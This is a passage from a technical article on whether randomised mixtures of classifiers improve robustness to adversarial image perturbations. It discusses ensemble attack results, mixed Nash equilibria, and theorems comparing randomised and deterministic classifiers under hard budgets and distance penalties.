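| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

The mixture did worse than the single network for all five designs, under both L2 and L∞, and on three other image datasets. Accuracy was highest when the defender always used the first network. The mixtures used it about 90% of the time, and 90% of 45.66% is 41.1%, close to the ResNet-20 result. The second network therefore seems to have added almost no accuracy under attack.

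Running the old attack more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed this. With ten random restarts, the ResNet-20 mixture's measured accuracy rose slightly, to 62.95%. The restarts found images with a higher average loss, but a higher loss doesn't always mean more errors.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a mixture of three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on attacks aimed at the others. The mixture's accuracy was 43.36% under adapted PGD but 14.88% under ARC, so a single perturbation must often have fooled more than one network.

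These results refute the trained defence but not Theorem 2. The theorem requires an exact best response that changes only the labels in the strip, and a network trained on attacked images may be wrong in many other places. The experiments also used a hard budget with no penalty, so they did not test the theorem. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, later derived conditions under which mixtures are useful, and reported that a new training method, BARRE, held up against strong L∞ attacks.

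### When both sides randomise

The attacker can also randomise. In the game with two filters, an attacker who uses X two thirds of the time gets 0.4 against either filter. The defender's fair coin also holds the attacker to 0.4, so neither side can gain by changing strategy, and the two strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that under a hard budget the game has the same value whichever side commits first, as long as both can randomise. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, and the defender can get as close to optimal as they like. With a finite set of classifiers, the defender can reach the optimum, so an exact equilibrium exists.

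Their theorem also covers some other limits on the attacker, but not a penalty, and Pinot and colleagues left open whether any classifier is best in their penalised game. The penalty, like the error rate, is an average over the attacker's moves, so the same kind of proof should work when a hard budget also applies.

To find the equilibrium, Meunier and colleagues gave algorithms for choosing the best mixture from a finite set of classifiers. Xie and colleagues extended the approach to networks whose weights vary continuously, and proved that an idealised, continuous-time version of their algorithm converges.

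### When a single classifier does as well

Meunier and colleagues use an example on a line to show why randomising can help. Half the inputs are cats at 0, and the rest are dogs, split equally between −1 and 1. One classifier answers "dog" only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. With a hard budget of 1, the attacker can make either classifier wrong on every input. Choosing between them by coin toss lowers the robust error from 1 to 0.75.

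But a classifier that always answers "cat" has a robust error of only 0.5. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, that with two classes and a hard budget, for every randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well.

Each threshold t from 0 to 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "dog" wherever the randomised classifier would say "dog" with probability t or more. The randomised classifier's robust error is the average of these classifiers' robust errors over all t, so at least one of them is as good. In the example, thresholds up to 0.5 give a classifier that answers "dog" on both sides, with a robust error of 1. Higher thresholds give the one that always answers "cat", with a robust error of 0.5. The randomised classifier's robust error is the average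 of the two, 0.75.

The argument fails once distance is penalised. The last column of this table gives the penalised score at λ = 0.8, with no hard budget.

| Classifier | Robust error at a budget of 1 | V at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" on one side only | 1 | 0.70 |
| "Dog" on both sides | 1 | 0.60 |
| Always "cat" | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss between the two one-sided classifiers | 0.75 | 0.35 |

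No single classifier scores below 0.5 here, so the coin toss beats them all. An attacker with a hard budget will make any move within it that has some chance of success, because such moves carry no penalty. With the distance penalty, moving a cat to −½ incurs a penalty of 0.4. Against the coin toss, this move succeeds 50% of the time, so the attacker's average net gain is only 0.1. Against the classifier that answers "dog" on both sides, it always succeeds and the net gain is 0.6.

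This explains why Theorem 2 and the result of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues don't conflict, although one favours mixtures and the other doesn't. A mixture can also help under a hard budget if the defender has only a limited set of classifiers. The mixture's robust error equals the average robust error of its members minus a quantity that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the expected matching penny gap. For a single input, the gap is the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool by using a separate move against each classifier, minus the largest share that one move can fool.

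For the two classifiers that erred at 1 on different axes, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at a budget of 1.2. The gap is zero at a budget of 1.42, because the attacker can reach (1, 1) and fool both classifiers. In another of their examples, no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/3, but a mixture of two linear classifiers has a robust error of 1/4.

The deterministic classifier that matches a mixture of networks is a weighted vote among them. The vote has to run every network on each input, whereas the mixture runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider this saving in computation a good reason to keep looking for mixtures that work.

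Strategic classification is closer to the penalised game. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) derives a condition under which the best mixture beats the best deterministic classifier in the defender's set, and illustrates it on artificial data.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, randomising can help under a hard budget even if the defender can use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally common inputs of different classes, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to the same point, where a deterministic classifier can be right about only one of them. A deterministic classifier can therefore protect at most two of the five inputs, so its robust error is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier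 can label each input correctly half the time, wherever the attacker moves it, for a robust error of 1/2.

The advantage of a randomised classifier can be much larger. Suppose there are K inputs of different classes, and the attacker can move any two of them to the same point but never three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, so its robust error is 1 − 1/K, while a randomised classifier can still achieve 1/2. With ten classes, the errors are 0.9 and 0.5.

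Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomising can help only if the data contain certain patterns in which inputs the attacker can move to the same point. One is a ring with an odd number of inputs, at least five, in which only neighbours can be moved to the same point. Another is a group in which every pair can be moved to the same point but the whole group can't. The second pattern is impossible under L∞. Even when such a pattern exists, randomising may not help, and deciding whether the advantage reaches a given size is co-NP-complete.

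A deterministic classifier can have a robust error of zero if no two inputs of different classes are close enough for the attacker to bring together. This was true of Pydi and Jog's sample of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs at the usual budget, so mixing classifiers could help on those images only by compensating for the limits of the networks we can train.
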